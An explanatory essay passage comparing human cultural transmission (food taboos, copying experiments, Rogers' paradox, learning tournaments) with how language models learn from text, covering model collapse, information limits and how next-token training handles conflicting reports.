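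The researchers asked mothers which of 17 foods were taboo in pregnancy. Over 87 per cent named each of the five toxic kinds on the list: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. Fewer than 5 per cent named staples such as yams or cassava. The researchers also took detailed reproductive histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and compared how often the same women had been ill from fish at different times of life:

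| Period of a woman's life | Fish poisonings per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% |
| Pregnant | 4.3% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |

The poisoning rate for pregnancy as a whole is nearly 40 per cent below the ordinary rate, but part of that drop has nothing to do with taboos, because many women find the smell of any fish disgusting in the first three months. Over the last 28 weeks the drop is about 30 per cent. Henrich and Henrich are cautious about attributing this to the taboos, because nearly all the women observed them, leaving no comparison group, and something else about pregnancy or breastfeeding could have lowered the rates. However, breastfeeding women were poisoned least even though they reported craving fish and needed more food.

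Most of the 44 women who said how they had learned the taboos named a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law. Almost a third named village elders, and almost a quarter named *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" with a reputation for knowing about medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned any experience of their own, and all of those had learned from other people too. Villagers largely agreed on who the wise women were, and one received 60 nominations. This is roughly what one would expect if women learn from their families first and then correct what they learned by consulting people they respect.

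Some people may have understood the reasons for the taboos. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* records what people in other parts of the country know about toxic fish. They can say which reefs have dangerous moray eels, and they regard one species as toxic only in the season of an edible seaworm. In villages where more than half the adults have been poisoned, somebody could well have reasoned that a pregnant woman should avoid the most toxic fish. The interviews can't show how the taboos began, because they are about how women learn them now. The case for a slow, blind process is that the danger is hard to learn from experience. Most of the fish carry too little toxin to make anyone ill, villagers eat them regularly, and moray eel and turtle are prized. A woman who had eaten moray a hundred times without harm would have good reason to ignore the taboo.

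The taboos also include mistakes. About a fifth of the women avoided meat from land animals, almost always pork, and a minority avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic. Henrich and Henrich suspect that women who had received unclear advice extended the taboo on moray eels to freshwater eels because the two look similar. Consistent with this, the women who avoided freshwater eels agreed less with the village consensus on the other foods, at 87 per cent against 93. A needless rule like this may last because it does little harm, since a woman who gives up eel for a year can eat something else. Elsewhere, a taboo may have no known benefit. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, on pregnant women in South Africa's Eastern Cape, found that no research had established a link between the forbidden foods and the harms women feared from them.

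### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Nobody observed the taboos or the manioc recipe developing, so in 2019 Maxime Derex and his colleagues reproduced the process in a laboratory with French university students. Each student tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by adjusting the position of a weight on each of its four spokes. Moving the weights closer to the axle speeds up the wheel by making it easier to spin, and arranging them off-centre can speed it up by giving it a better start.

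Fourteen chains of five students took part in the main version. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the last two settings and their results. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, cutting the time for a run from about 29 seconds to 25. The best possible speed was around 154. Scores on the prediction test did not rise, averaging 4.6 out of ten at the start of the chains and 4.5 at the end, somewhat better than guessing.

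In another fourteen chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel for their successor, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors, and a student who inherited a one-factor theory tended to try only wheels that fitted it. These students understood that factor better than students without a theory did, but they understood the other factor less well. Explanations handed down with a practice can therefore narrow what the next person notices.

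Morin called the study "very clever and flawlessly executed" in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, but he denied that it showed understanding is unimportant. Imperfect understanding is still some understanding, he said, and learners "do not tinker at random". The students had avoided settings that would have reduced both the acceleration and the speed. The experimenters noticed this too and agreed that good intuitions had probably sped up the improvement. Their result therefore shows only that people with a rough feel for a problem can together come close to the best solution, even if none of them can explain why it is best.

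For the comparison with language models, the students' tests on the track matter more than their theories. They managed without understanding the wheel correctly, but each of them let it roll and saw how long it took. If they had only passed settings along without releasing the wheel, they could not have told an improvement from a mistake.

### Whether children learn by imitation

All these cases depend on the assumption that people copy a great deal, but Sutton denies that imitation is a basic process. Research on foragers is a fair test of his claim, because he treated school as an exception and forager children get little schooling.

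The classic figures come from the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the forests of Central Africa. In 1986 Barry Hewlett and Luca Cavalli-Sforza reported how Aka adults, adolescents and children said they had learned 50 skills. About four-fifths of the answers named parents. The survey recorded whom people remembered as their teachers but didn't measure how much of a skill came from watching and how much from practice, so it can't show what percentage of learning was social.

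Its estimate of the parents' share is probably too high as well. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, explain that adults recalling how they learned a skill tend to credit whoever introduced it or whoever their culture expects to teach it. Among the Chabu of Ethiopia, 80 per cent of adult men said they had learned to hunt with spears from their fathers. But when researchers asked adolescents whom they preferred to go spear hunting with, 14 per cent named their fathers and 42 per cent named other adults. *Where innovations flourish* cites observations of Hadza and BaYaka foragers aged 3 to 18 in which about three-quarters of the teaching went from child to child.

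These corrections concern which people children learn from, so they don't help Sutton much. The evidence closest to his claim is about whether imitation or practice comes first. *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* reports that children began foraging and using tools by observing and imitating older people, and later learned mostly by practising. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of many such studies, also finds that social learning comes before individual learning. Sutton is right that children learn much through practice, but he has the order wrong, at least for these skills, because they practise what they have already seen someone do.

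Experiments on overimitation are harder still for him to explain. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstration included poking the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied the useless poking. When it was transparent and they could see the stick hit a barrier, they mostly skipped the poking. The children copied the poking with both boxes.

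Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) then tried to stop children from copying unnecessary steps. They trained three- to five-year-olds to pick out such steps in an adult's actions and praised them for doing so. The children still copied unnecessary steps on new objects, even after being directly warned not to. The researchers concluded that children who watch an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically assume that each action is part of how the object works. Other psychologists think that children copy to fit in, or because they see the extra step as a rule. A child who copies this way would keep both the two-day wait for manioc and many pointless rituals.

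Children don't copy everything, though. *Imitation versus Innovation* cites experiments in which children left out an adult's failed attempts, mistakes and inefficient actions, and copied what the adult seemed to be trying to do. How much they copy appears to depend on whether they think an action was intended and how much they can see of its effects.

Studies of newborns give Patel's side little support. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old stuck out their tongues after an adult did, which suggested that imitation is present from birth. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 babies over their first nine weeks and tested eleven gestures. The babies were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing a different one. Meltzoff and others objected to the method and found tongue imitation in a reanalysis of the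 same data. The question remains open, but it matters little here, since children can come to depend on imitation whether or not they are born with it.

### Whether text has passed through a similar filter

In the traditional cases, a practice stays reliable because of what happens to the families and villages that follow it, not because learners judge it for themselves. If villagers who eat badly treated manioc are often ill, fewer people will want to copy them. In Yasawa, the process also depends on women choosing the right people to consult. If the wise women had earned their reputation for something unrelated to health, learners would have copied them just as faithfully without benefiting.

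Most Yasawan women never check the taboos and don't seem worse informed for it. This gives defenders of language models an answer to critics who want each learner to check occasionally. If centuries of consequences have filtered a library's contents in the same way, a model trained on the library inherits the results without testing anything.

Some text has been filtered in this way. If a printed recipe produces a collapsed cake, a cook may complain, and the next edition will call for less baking powder. Programmers run published code, report the errors and copy the repaired version. A model trained on the corrected text benefits from those trials without having taken part in them. Text can also preserve an explanation that a tradition lacks. A model trained on Dufour's measurements has been exposed to the reason for the two-day wait, and can in principle repeat it to a cook who has never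 heard it.

But people can copy a text without using it, which weakens the defender's answer. A woman who adopts a taboo also eats according to it, so the taboo has been tried once more by the time she passes it on. By contrast, a clerk can transcribe a remedy he'll never take, and a website can repost it to thousands of readers who won't take it either, so the remedy spreads without being tested again. Bad written advice also doesn't usually harm its author, whereas a family that treats its manioc badly is harmed by eating it. Writing that nobody acts on lasts for other reasons, such as being entertaining or flattering the people who pay for copies.

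In pretraining, a claim that appears a thousand times pushes the model's weights a thousand times, whether a thousand people tried it or one person's version was reposted. This resembles copying the majority, which preserves what is common without improving it. Developers do select their training text, and preferring respected sources is a little like the villagers' preference for wise women. Both work only where the reputation was earned by being right.

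So the filter on text is strongest in subjects where people act on what they read and soon find out whether it worked. Harms that appear slowly are a problem for both tradition and text. For example, Henrich's sceptical cook could write up her shorter recipe in good faith, and her readers could report for years that it had served them well.

### Models as cultural technologies

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik takes this comparison with culture further than most defenders of language models would like. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argue that it is a mistake to ask how intelligent a model is, because a model is a cultural technology, like print, rather than an individual agent.

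The argument distinguishes transmission from truth. Some mental processes pass on a representation faithfully, whether or not it is accurate, and a child needs them to learn a language or a custom. Others are used to infer what the world is like from evidence, and new evidence can overturn the conclusions. Cumulative culture needs both, since imitation would be useless if nobody discovered anything. Gopnik and her colleagues classify language models as transmission, so they accept that models acquire real knowledge from text but deny that they can add to it.

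They tested this with everyday objects. Participants had to solve a problem without the usual tool, such as holding a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. They could choose a coffee lid, which goes with the sleeve but doesn't help, a plant pot, which would work, or a succulent, which is irrelevant. In a separate task they only had to say which object went best with the usual tool. The first task was meant to measure innovation and the second imitation:

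| Group | Chose the object that would work | Chose the object that goes with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged three to seven | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| 30 adults | 95.7% | 84.9% |

The language models, which included GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, scored nearly as well as humans at matching objects. They were much worse at finding a substitute tool and tended to choose the coffee lid. They also did badly with the "blicket detector", a box that lights up when certain blocks are put on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them, but the models struggled to do so from descriptions of the children's trials.

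These results concern models from 2023 and aren't evidence about what current ones can do. A high score from a newer model wouldn't settle the argument either. *Imitation versus Innovation* proposes that a model's ability to reproduce a skill suggests that the skill can be acquired by imitation. By that rule, a model that chose the plant pot would show only that choosing plant pots can be learned from text. On this interpretation, the test can do little but count against the models. A fairer test would use a problem whose answer nobody had written down and let the model try out its ideas, as the children could with the blocks.

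In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans extended the idea from cultural technologies to social ones, comparing large models with markets and bureaucracies as well as with print. A market price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know in a form others can use, although the price itself does not think. Farrell and his colleagues wanted the debate to move from whether models will become superhuman agents to how the technology changes society and who gains or loses.

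I find the comparison persuasive for a model that has only been through pretraining, but less so for everything that can be built around one. Unlike a printing press, which reproduces the same page every time, a model produces new combinations of what it has read, and cumulative culture needs these as well as faithful copies. Most will be useless, as most changes to a bow are. AlphaProof uses a proof checker to pick out the good ones, and testing on the track served the same purpose for the students who improved the wheel without understanding it.

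## When copying pays and when it needs someone to check

The students who improved the wheel copied one another's settings, but each of them also released the wheel and timed it. A community could save effort by having most people copy while a few test. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modeled this arrangement mathematically. In his model, copying spreads through a population but leaves it no better off.

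### Rogers's model

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, argued against the assumption that culture must benefit a species if natural selection produced the capacity for it. In his illustration, a rat that tries unfamiliar foods discovers new things to eat but sometimes poisons itself. A rat that copies an elder's diet runs less risk but misses any food the elder never tried. In the model, an individual learner loses some fitness in finding out which behaviour suits the present environment. A social learner copies a random member of the previous generation, and the simplest version of the model has no fitness penalty for copying.

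Suppose that the right behaviour is worth b and the wrong one is worth nothing. Individual learners always find the right one and pay c, so each ends up with b − c. From one generation to the next the environment changes with probability u, and after a change the old behaviour is wrong. Let p be the share of the population that copies, and q the probability that a copier is right. A copier is right only if the environment has stayed the same and the person she copied was right. That person was either an individual learner, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability q. Once q has settled down,

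q = (1 − u) × [(1 − p) + p × q]

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p)

(In Rogers's own version a wrong behaviour does harm and the environment can change back, so an outdated copy is worth nothing only on average, but the formula is the same.)

With b = 1, c = 0.2 and u = 0.1, an individual learner always ends up with 0.8. The other results depend on how many people copy:

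| Share who copy | Copier's chance of being right | Average payoff | Share of the whole population who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 97% |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 89% |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 77% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.51 | 53% |

The first few copiers earn 0.9, more than individual learners do, so copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Once more than about 56 per cent of the population copies, copiers earn less than individual learners and their share shrinks. The population therefore settles where the two strategies earn the same, so bq = b − c, or q = 1 − c/b. In the example, q is 0.8 and p is about 0.56. Everyone then earns 0.8 on average, the same as if nobody had copied. Later researchers named this result Rogers' paradox.

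The payoff stays the same because the copiers' savings exactly make up for their mistakes, but the share of the population with the right behaviour falls from 100 per cent without copying to 89 per cent at the equilibrium. Copying has therefore made this population worse if the aim is knowledge rather than payoff.

Some copying would raise the average payoff, which peaks at about 0.82 when roughly a third of the population copies. But nobody has a reason to stop there, because a copier still gets a higher payoff than an individual learner. Economists have found a similar free-rider problem in models where people can watch one another try things out. According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, these models predict less exploration than would be best for the group, although the evidence from experiments is mixed.

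Rogers also calculated how rarely the environment would have to change for a population to copy heavily and still behave appropriately. If 90% of the population copied, a correlation of 0.9 between behaviour and environment would require changes to be 162 generations apart on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

He thought human culture was plainly useful, and inferred that the model must lack whatever makes it so. The learners in his model don't seek out successful people to copy, don't favour useful behaviours, and never improve on what they copied. They also don't choose between copying and finding out for themselves according to how good the available information is. The women of Yasawa differ from these learners in the first of these ways, because they consult the wise women after learning from their mothers.

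### Copying first and testing afterwards

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995) that Rogers's result holds as long as copying's only benefit is to spare the copier the effort of learning individually. Copying can raise the average payoff only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda analysed a simple strategy that does this in *Critical social learning* (2007). The learner first tries out what she has copied, and learns individually only if it proves unsatisfactory.

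If everyone in the example copies and then tests, everyone has the right behaviour by the end of each generation. The next generation copies it, and nine times in ten the environment hasn't changed, so the copied behaviour works. Otherwise, the learner discards it and loses 0.2 finding the new right behaviour. The average payoff is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, before subtracting the loss from testing. Copying and then testing beats learning alone if a test reduces the payoff by less than 0.18.

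Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning. Once it is common, neither of the other two can replace it unless people copy very inaccurately, the environment is highly variable, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

The figure of 0.98 assumes that the test is accurate. If the test instead misses a wrong copy with probability e, the share of people who end up right is (1 − e) / (1 − (1 − u)e). With e = 0.5, that is 91 per cent, the same as if half the population copied without testing and the other half learned individually. With e = 1, testing doesn't help, because the first change in the environment leaves everyone with a wrong behaviour that passes every test. Henrich's sceptical cook, whose test could not detect slow poisoning, is close to this case.

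Rejecting behaviour worth copying does less harm than copying a mistake. The learner wastes some effort, but she still arrives at the right behaviour if she has a way of finding out what it is. A reader who notices that two guidebooks disagree about a ferry knows that at least one is wrong, but she can't tell which unless she goes to the harbour or asks someone who has.

### A tournament that copiers won

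Mathematical models can compare only a few strategies at a time. To compare many more, a group that included Boyd and Enquist offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy in a computer tournament. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) reports on the 104 entries. Each entry was a set of rules for simulated agents, which could choose among 100 behaviours. Most behaviours had small payoffs, a few had large ones, and any payoff could change. In each round an agent could try a new behaviour at random and learn its exact payoff, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew. Only the last option earned anything. Agents with higher average payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their rules.

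Copying had no built-in advantage. It took as long as trying something new, and it sometimes returned the wrong behaviour or a wrong estimate of the payoff. In the first stage, 53 per cent of attempts to copy taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour. Even so, the entries that copied most tended to score highest. The winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to older information. When the organisers altered it to learn only by trial and error, it came last among the finalists.

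Copying won because the agents had already filtered the behaviours they displayed. An agent that knows several behaviours will normally use the one with the highest payoff. If payoffs follow the kind of distribution used in the tournament, with an average of 1, a behaviour picked at random has an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.5 for an agent that uses the better of two behaviours, and to about 2.3 for one that uses the best of five. An observer who copies these agents benefits from their comparisons without having to make them. Copying did badly in simulations that removed this filtering.

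Rendell and colleagues also tested each finalist in a population of its own and found that the higher an entry had placed in the tournament, the lower its agents' average payoff tended to be. When copying errors were switched off, the entries that only copied could not sustain high payoffs on their own, because those errors had been their only source of new behaviours. They still placed first and second in mixed populations, where other entries discovered new behaviours for them to copy. A strategy can be the best choice for each agent but a poor one for everybody to adopt, much as in Rogers's model.

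The result supports learning from text less strongly than it may seem, because agents could observe only what others were using to earn a payoff, whereas written advice can spread without anyone following it.

A second tournament let agents spend time improving a behaviour they already knew. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports that improvements made everyone better off, because others could copy them, but were seldom worth the time for the agent who made them. The best of the 51 entries improved behaviours only under restricted conditions. In populations whose behaviours were already highly refined, nearly anything an agent copied was good, so agents that copied once and never learned again could displace these more sophisticated entries, and the variety of behaviours collapsed at the same time.

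This suggests why it could be sensible for people to trust what they inherit in a society with a long history of improvement. But the simulation's assumptions favoured blind copying, because a change in the environment could alter a behaviour's basic benefit while the gains from refining it always survived. Real improvements can lose their value all at once, as when a developer withdraws a computer program and years of tips for using it become useless.

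People seem more reluctant to copy than the winning agents. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several research groups have found that people in laboratory experiments copy less than is optimal in the models. That reluctance may put the individual at a disadvantage, but in Rogers's model it would keep more people learning directly from the world.

### A training corpus as a population of learners

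In a language model's training text, the individual learners are the people who write down what they found out for themselves, such as a reporter at a flood, a chemist who publishes a measurement, or a programmer who describes a fix after running the code. The copiers restate these reports in textbooks, essays and rewritten news stories. A language model trained on this text is also a copier, and its output adds more copies if later models train on it.

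The probability u becomes the chance that a claim goes out of date between one telling and the next, and it varies widely between subjects. If 90 per cent of the documents on a subject are copies, a copied claim is right 47 per cent of the time when u is 0.1 and 99 per cent of the time when u is 0.001. A corpus of mostly copies is therefore reliable for the capital of Australia but not for the price of a train ticket. This supports the defenders of language models, since much of what people want to know changes slowly.

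Careless copying makes copied claims less reliable, just as a changing world does. If each retelling has a one in twenty chance of turning a true claim into a false one, and 90 per cent of the documents are copies, then a copied claim is right only about 66 per cent of the time, even if the fact never changes. This assumes that each copier relies on one earlier document chosen at random. A learner can do better by pooling many reports of the same fact if the errors are scattered, but not if most of the reports are out of date.

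Suppose that, starting from the equilibrium in the example, people publish half as many first-hand reports while the amount of copied text stays the same. The share of copies rises from 56 to 71 per cent, and their accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.72. Doubling the copied text without changing the number of first-hand reports has the same effect in the formula. In practice, extra copies are less serious, because the original reports still exist and a reader or developer who can recognise them can ignore the copies. Reports that were never published can't be recovered this way. Publication can fall even if people keep finding things out. For example, a programmer who solves a problem in conversation with a chatbot may test the solution carefully but never post it, so nobody else can copy what she learned.

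The equilibrium is the part of Rogers's model that fits a corpus least well. His copiers suffer when their information is out of date, which stops copying from spreading past 56 per cent. But someone who fills a website with rewritten articles earns money from visits whether or not the articles are right. Unless readers notice the errors and go elsewhere, nothing reduces the share of copies, and the lower rows of the table become possible.

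### People and AI learning from each other

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI system to a simulated population of 1,000 people. The people could find out for themselves, copy another person, or copy the AI, which carried no penalty. After each round the AI learned from the whole population, so its chance of being right matched the population's average. The population reached the same equilibrium as it did without the AI. The equilibrium also stayed the same when copying other people carried a higher penalty or was less reliable, which made the AI relatively more attractive.

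An AI that does better than the average person would not escape Rogers's argument on that basis alone. If people did better by copying the AI than by finding things out themselves, more of them would copy it, and the AI would have fewer new discoveries to learn from.

Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. Withholding the AI whenever people could expect to do better alone made them rely on it much less but did not change the equilibrium. Letting people see the AI's answer and work out their own if it was wrong raised the equilibrium, though by less when the world changed very fast. This is the strategy of Enquist and colleagues, and it needs the same assumption. In the simulation's formula, a person ends up wrong only if the AI was wrong and her own attempt also failed, so she never accepts a wrong answer from the AI. But Collins and colleagues cite research in which people accepted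 a model's mistaken output as correct, so the benefit is likely to be smaller in real use than in the simulation.

The population's understanding also suffered when the AI updated too rarely, particularly in a fast-changing world. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training is in this position. Another change made people lose a tenth of their ability to find things out each time they learned from the AI. When they could copy only the AI, the population settled at a lower level of understanding than it reached without this loss. When they could also copy one another, which was less convenient but didn't reduce their ability, they gradually moved away from the AI and kept their understanding high. The size of the loss was assumed rather than measured, so the result shows only that such a loss could outweigh the convenience of learning from the AI.

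### Machine-written text and model collapse

Two search-marketing companies have tried to measure how much of the text on the web now comes from language models. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), Graphite ran a detection program on 65,000 English-language articles published since 2020. It classed about half of the newest ones as mostly machine-written. That share rose steeply after the release of ChatGPT, then levelled off during 2024. For *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025), Ahrefs examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025. It found some machine-written text on nearly three-quarters of them, but classed only 2.5 per cent as wholly machine-written.

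Neither figure measures the share of copies in Rogers's sense. Detectors make mistakes, developers don't train on everything they find, and you can't tell from a page's wording where its facts came from. A reporter who watched the flood is still an individual learner if a chatbot tidied up her notes, and someone who rewrites her story by hand is a copier.

The best-known warning about such text predates these measurements. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new set of texts, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, because a finite sample of a model's output often leaves out improbable material, which the next model then cannot learn. After several generations the output had degenerated into repetitive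 nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

The experiment replaced the human text with machine text in every generation. When Shumailov and his colleagues kept a tenth of the original data each time, the damage was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to all the earlier data, as happens on the web, where old pages mostly remain. Errors then stopped growing from generation to generation. Collapse is therefore a much greater danger for a developer who trains only on the output of earlier models than for one who keeps the human text.

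Texts can also drift without any retraining. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had groups of ten language-model agents pass stories around for ten rounds, rewriting them according to various instructions. Under most instructions, the stories grew more alike and less like the first versions. Agents told only to repeat a story stayed close to the original. These results are preliminary and come from a handful of runs. They also concern variety more than accuracy, because none of the stories was true or false.

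Keeping the old human text protects a model against collapse but doesn't solve the problem Rogers described. An archive of everything people wrote up to 2022 preserves rare words and unusual facts however much machine text developers add to it, but it can't include a change that happened in 2025. Somebody has to notice that change and publish it, and the more pages repeat the old answer, the harder it is for one new report to outweigh them.

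## What written reports keep of the observations behind them

Suppose a reporter stands on a bridge during a flood and sees the water reach the church steps at noon. She also notices the water's brown colour, the smell of diesel and how fast the branches are moving. Her story has room for three hundred words, and she uses them for the church, the families who had to leave and a remark by the mayor. Her editor cuts "as far as I could tell from the bridge". Two other newspapers rewrite the story without sending anyone. Ten years later her paper and its website are gone, so only the rewritten versions are still online. A company that collects training text downloads both and discards one as a near-duplicate. Pretraining on the remaining version adjusts the model's weights so that "church" becomes slightly more probable after "the water rose as far as the".

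By then most of what the reporter perceived has been lost. The phrase her editor cut was a serious loss because it told readers how far to trust the rest. Even the sentence that survives may barely affect the model's weights. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the pretraining text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it, so a model may be unable to produce a fact that appears only once in its corpus.

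The losses also follow a pattern. Newspapers report floods but not ordinary days, events in a village without a reporter go unrecorded, and laboratories publish their successes more readily than their failures. Anyone who took the surviving text as a fair sample of the world would greatly overestimate how common floods are.

### A limit on what a model can learn from text

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, sets a limit on how much a later step can recover. It uses a quantity called mutual information, written I(W; T), which is the amount by which reading T reduces uncertainty about W on average. The unit is the bit. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question is worth one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Let W be the state of the world, T the training text and M the trained model. If the world can affect the model only through the text, then

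I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T)

A model trained only on text holds no more information about the world than the text does, and the text in turn holds no more than its authors perceived. The original text no longer sets the limit if developers add photographs, hire experts to correct the model's answers or connect it to a search engine, because the model can then get information about the world from other sources.

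A model can reach conclusions that no author drew without violating the inequality. Suppose one newspaper reports that the flood passed the mill at nine, and another reports that it reached the church, six kilometres downstream, at noon. The flood was therefore moving at about two kilometres an hour. Neither author wrote this or could have worked it out without the other's report. A model that calculates the speed still adds no information about the river in the theorem's sense, because the two reports together already determine it.

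How much a learner extracts also depends on how much computing it can do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) expresses this with a second inequality. If I_b is the most information that any procedure with a computing budget of b can extract from a fixed body of evidence, and I is all the information that the evidence contains, then

I_b ≤ I_(b+1) ≤ I

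More computing power can bring a learner closer to the limit but never past it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives the example of BERT, an early language model that converts a sentence into lists of numbers. Those numbers contain no information that the sentence lacked, yet they are much more useful to other programs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that a learner with limited computing power can find more structure in data than went into generating them. For example, a learner with unlimited power could predict a simulated world by running its rules exactly, while a weaker one has to learn which kinds of object form in that world and how they behave.

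So the theorem supports critics of language models less than they might hope. It rules out recovering something that no text bears on, such as the height of the water at the mill on a night when nobody was there and nothing written since gives a clue. But it doesn't establish how close a model comes to the limit. It also concerns information rather than truth, so a witness who always says the opposite of what happened is as informative as an honest one if the reader knows he does this.

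### Combining reports of differing reliability

Suppose people disagree about whether the water reached the church. Bayes' rule tells a reader how to combine their reports. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

odds after the reports = odds before × one factor for each report

If a reporter is right with probability r, whichever answer is true, her factor is r / (1 − r) when she says yes and (1 − r) / r when she says no. Multiplying the factors assumes that the reporters make their mistakes independently.

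A reader starts with even odds that the water reached the church. A reporter who is right 90 per cent of the time says it did, which multiplies the odds by 9. Two others, each right 70 per cent of the time, say it did not, and each denial multiplies the odds by 3/7. The resulting odds are 9 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 1.65, or a probability of 62 per cent. The good reporter outweighs the two mediocre ones, but a third mediocre denial would lower the probability to 41 per cent.

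Now take eleven independent reporters, each right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11 − k) ≈ 0.92

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k reporters are right. The 92 per cent is an average over close votes and clear ones. After a vote of six to five, the majority answer has only a 70 per cent chance of being right, because ten of the reports cancel out. After nine to two, the chance is 99.7 per cent.

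If ten of the eleven witnesses copied the first, the group is right 70 per cent of the time, so the odds that its answer is correct are seven to three. A reader who thought the witnesses were independent would put the odds at (7/3)^11, or about 11,000 to one.

| Reports | Chance that the majority is right | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One reporter | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| Eleven independent reporters | 92% | 0.71 bits |
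| One reporter and ten copiers | 70% | 0.12 bits |

The example also illustrates the data processing inequality. Someone who remembers which side won the vote of eleven but forgets the margin keeps 0.60 bits of the 0.71.

On most subjects, some reports are independent and others are copies. Suppose three reporters saw the flood and eight websites copied one of them. That reporter's version wins any count of the eleven documents, so the count is right only as often as that reporter is, 70 per cent of the time. Counting each reporter once is right 78 per cent of the time, but the reader has to recognise the copies. She also has to know how reliable each reporter is, though she may be able to infer this from the reports. *REALM* (2026), a method for training language models on answers from people of unequal skill, estimates each person's expertise without any quality ratings. But it needs a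 record of who gave each answer, and web pages often don't name the person who made the observation.

### What a next-token predictor does with disagreement

Imagine a corpus in which 700 pages say that the water reached the church and 300 say that it didn't. If a model gives "yes" the probability p, its average loss on that word is

−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.7, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in the corpus. Its answers then depend on how its operator turns probabilities into words. Plain sampling draws each answer in proportion to its probability, so the model outputs "yes" seven times out of ten and does no better than a page picked at random. If the operator always takes the most likely answer, the model outputs "yes" every time.

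A setting called temperature covers the range in between. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the model in the example outputs yes 84 per cent of the time, and at 0.2, nearly 99 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100 per cent.

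Lowering the temperature helps when the minority is wrong. If 700 of the pages share a mistake, plain sampling gives the true answer 30 per cent of the time, sampling at a temperature of 0.2 gives it about 1 per cent of the time, and always taking the likeliest answer never gives it. A low temperature therefore filters out scattered mistakes but makes a widely shared one almost certain to appear, and nothing in the probabilities distinguishes the two cases.

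In a dialogue on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a speaker named Owain describes a model's immediate answer as a majority vote among its training documents, with more weight given to documents that resemble the question. He admits that this is too simple, since models can answer elementary mathematics questions that appear in none of those documents. But he expects such voting to fail where nearly everyone has the same bias.

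Training may also slightly favour true versions over false ones when both are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only matched these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59 per cent. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage. When the consistent false version was also four times as common, the model favoured it in 90 per cent of comparisons.

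The contrast between random and consistent errors held in models of up to three billion weights, which is still small by current standards. One false rule of a different design did lose ground to the truth, and Krestnikov leaves open why. Otherwise, the models resisted unpredictable errors but not errors that formed a pattern. This is worrying for text about the world, where a mistaken theory usually produces consistent errors.

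### Outplaying the players in the training data

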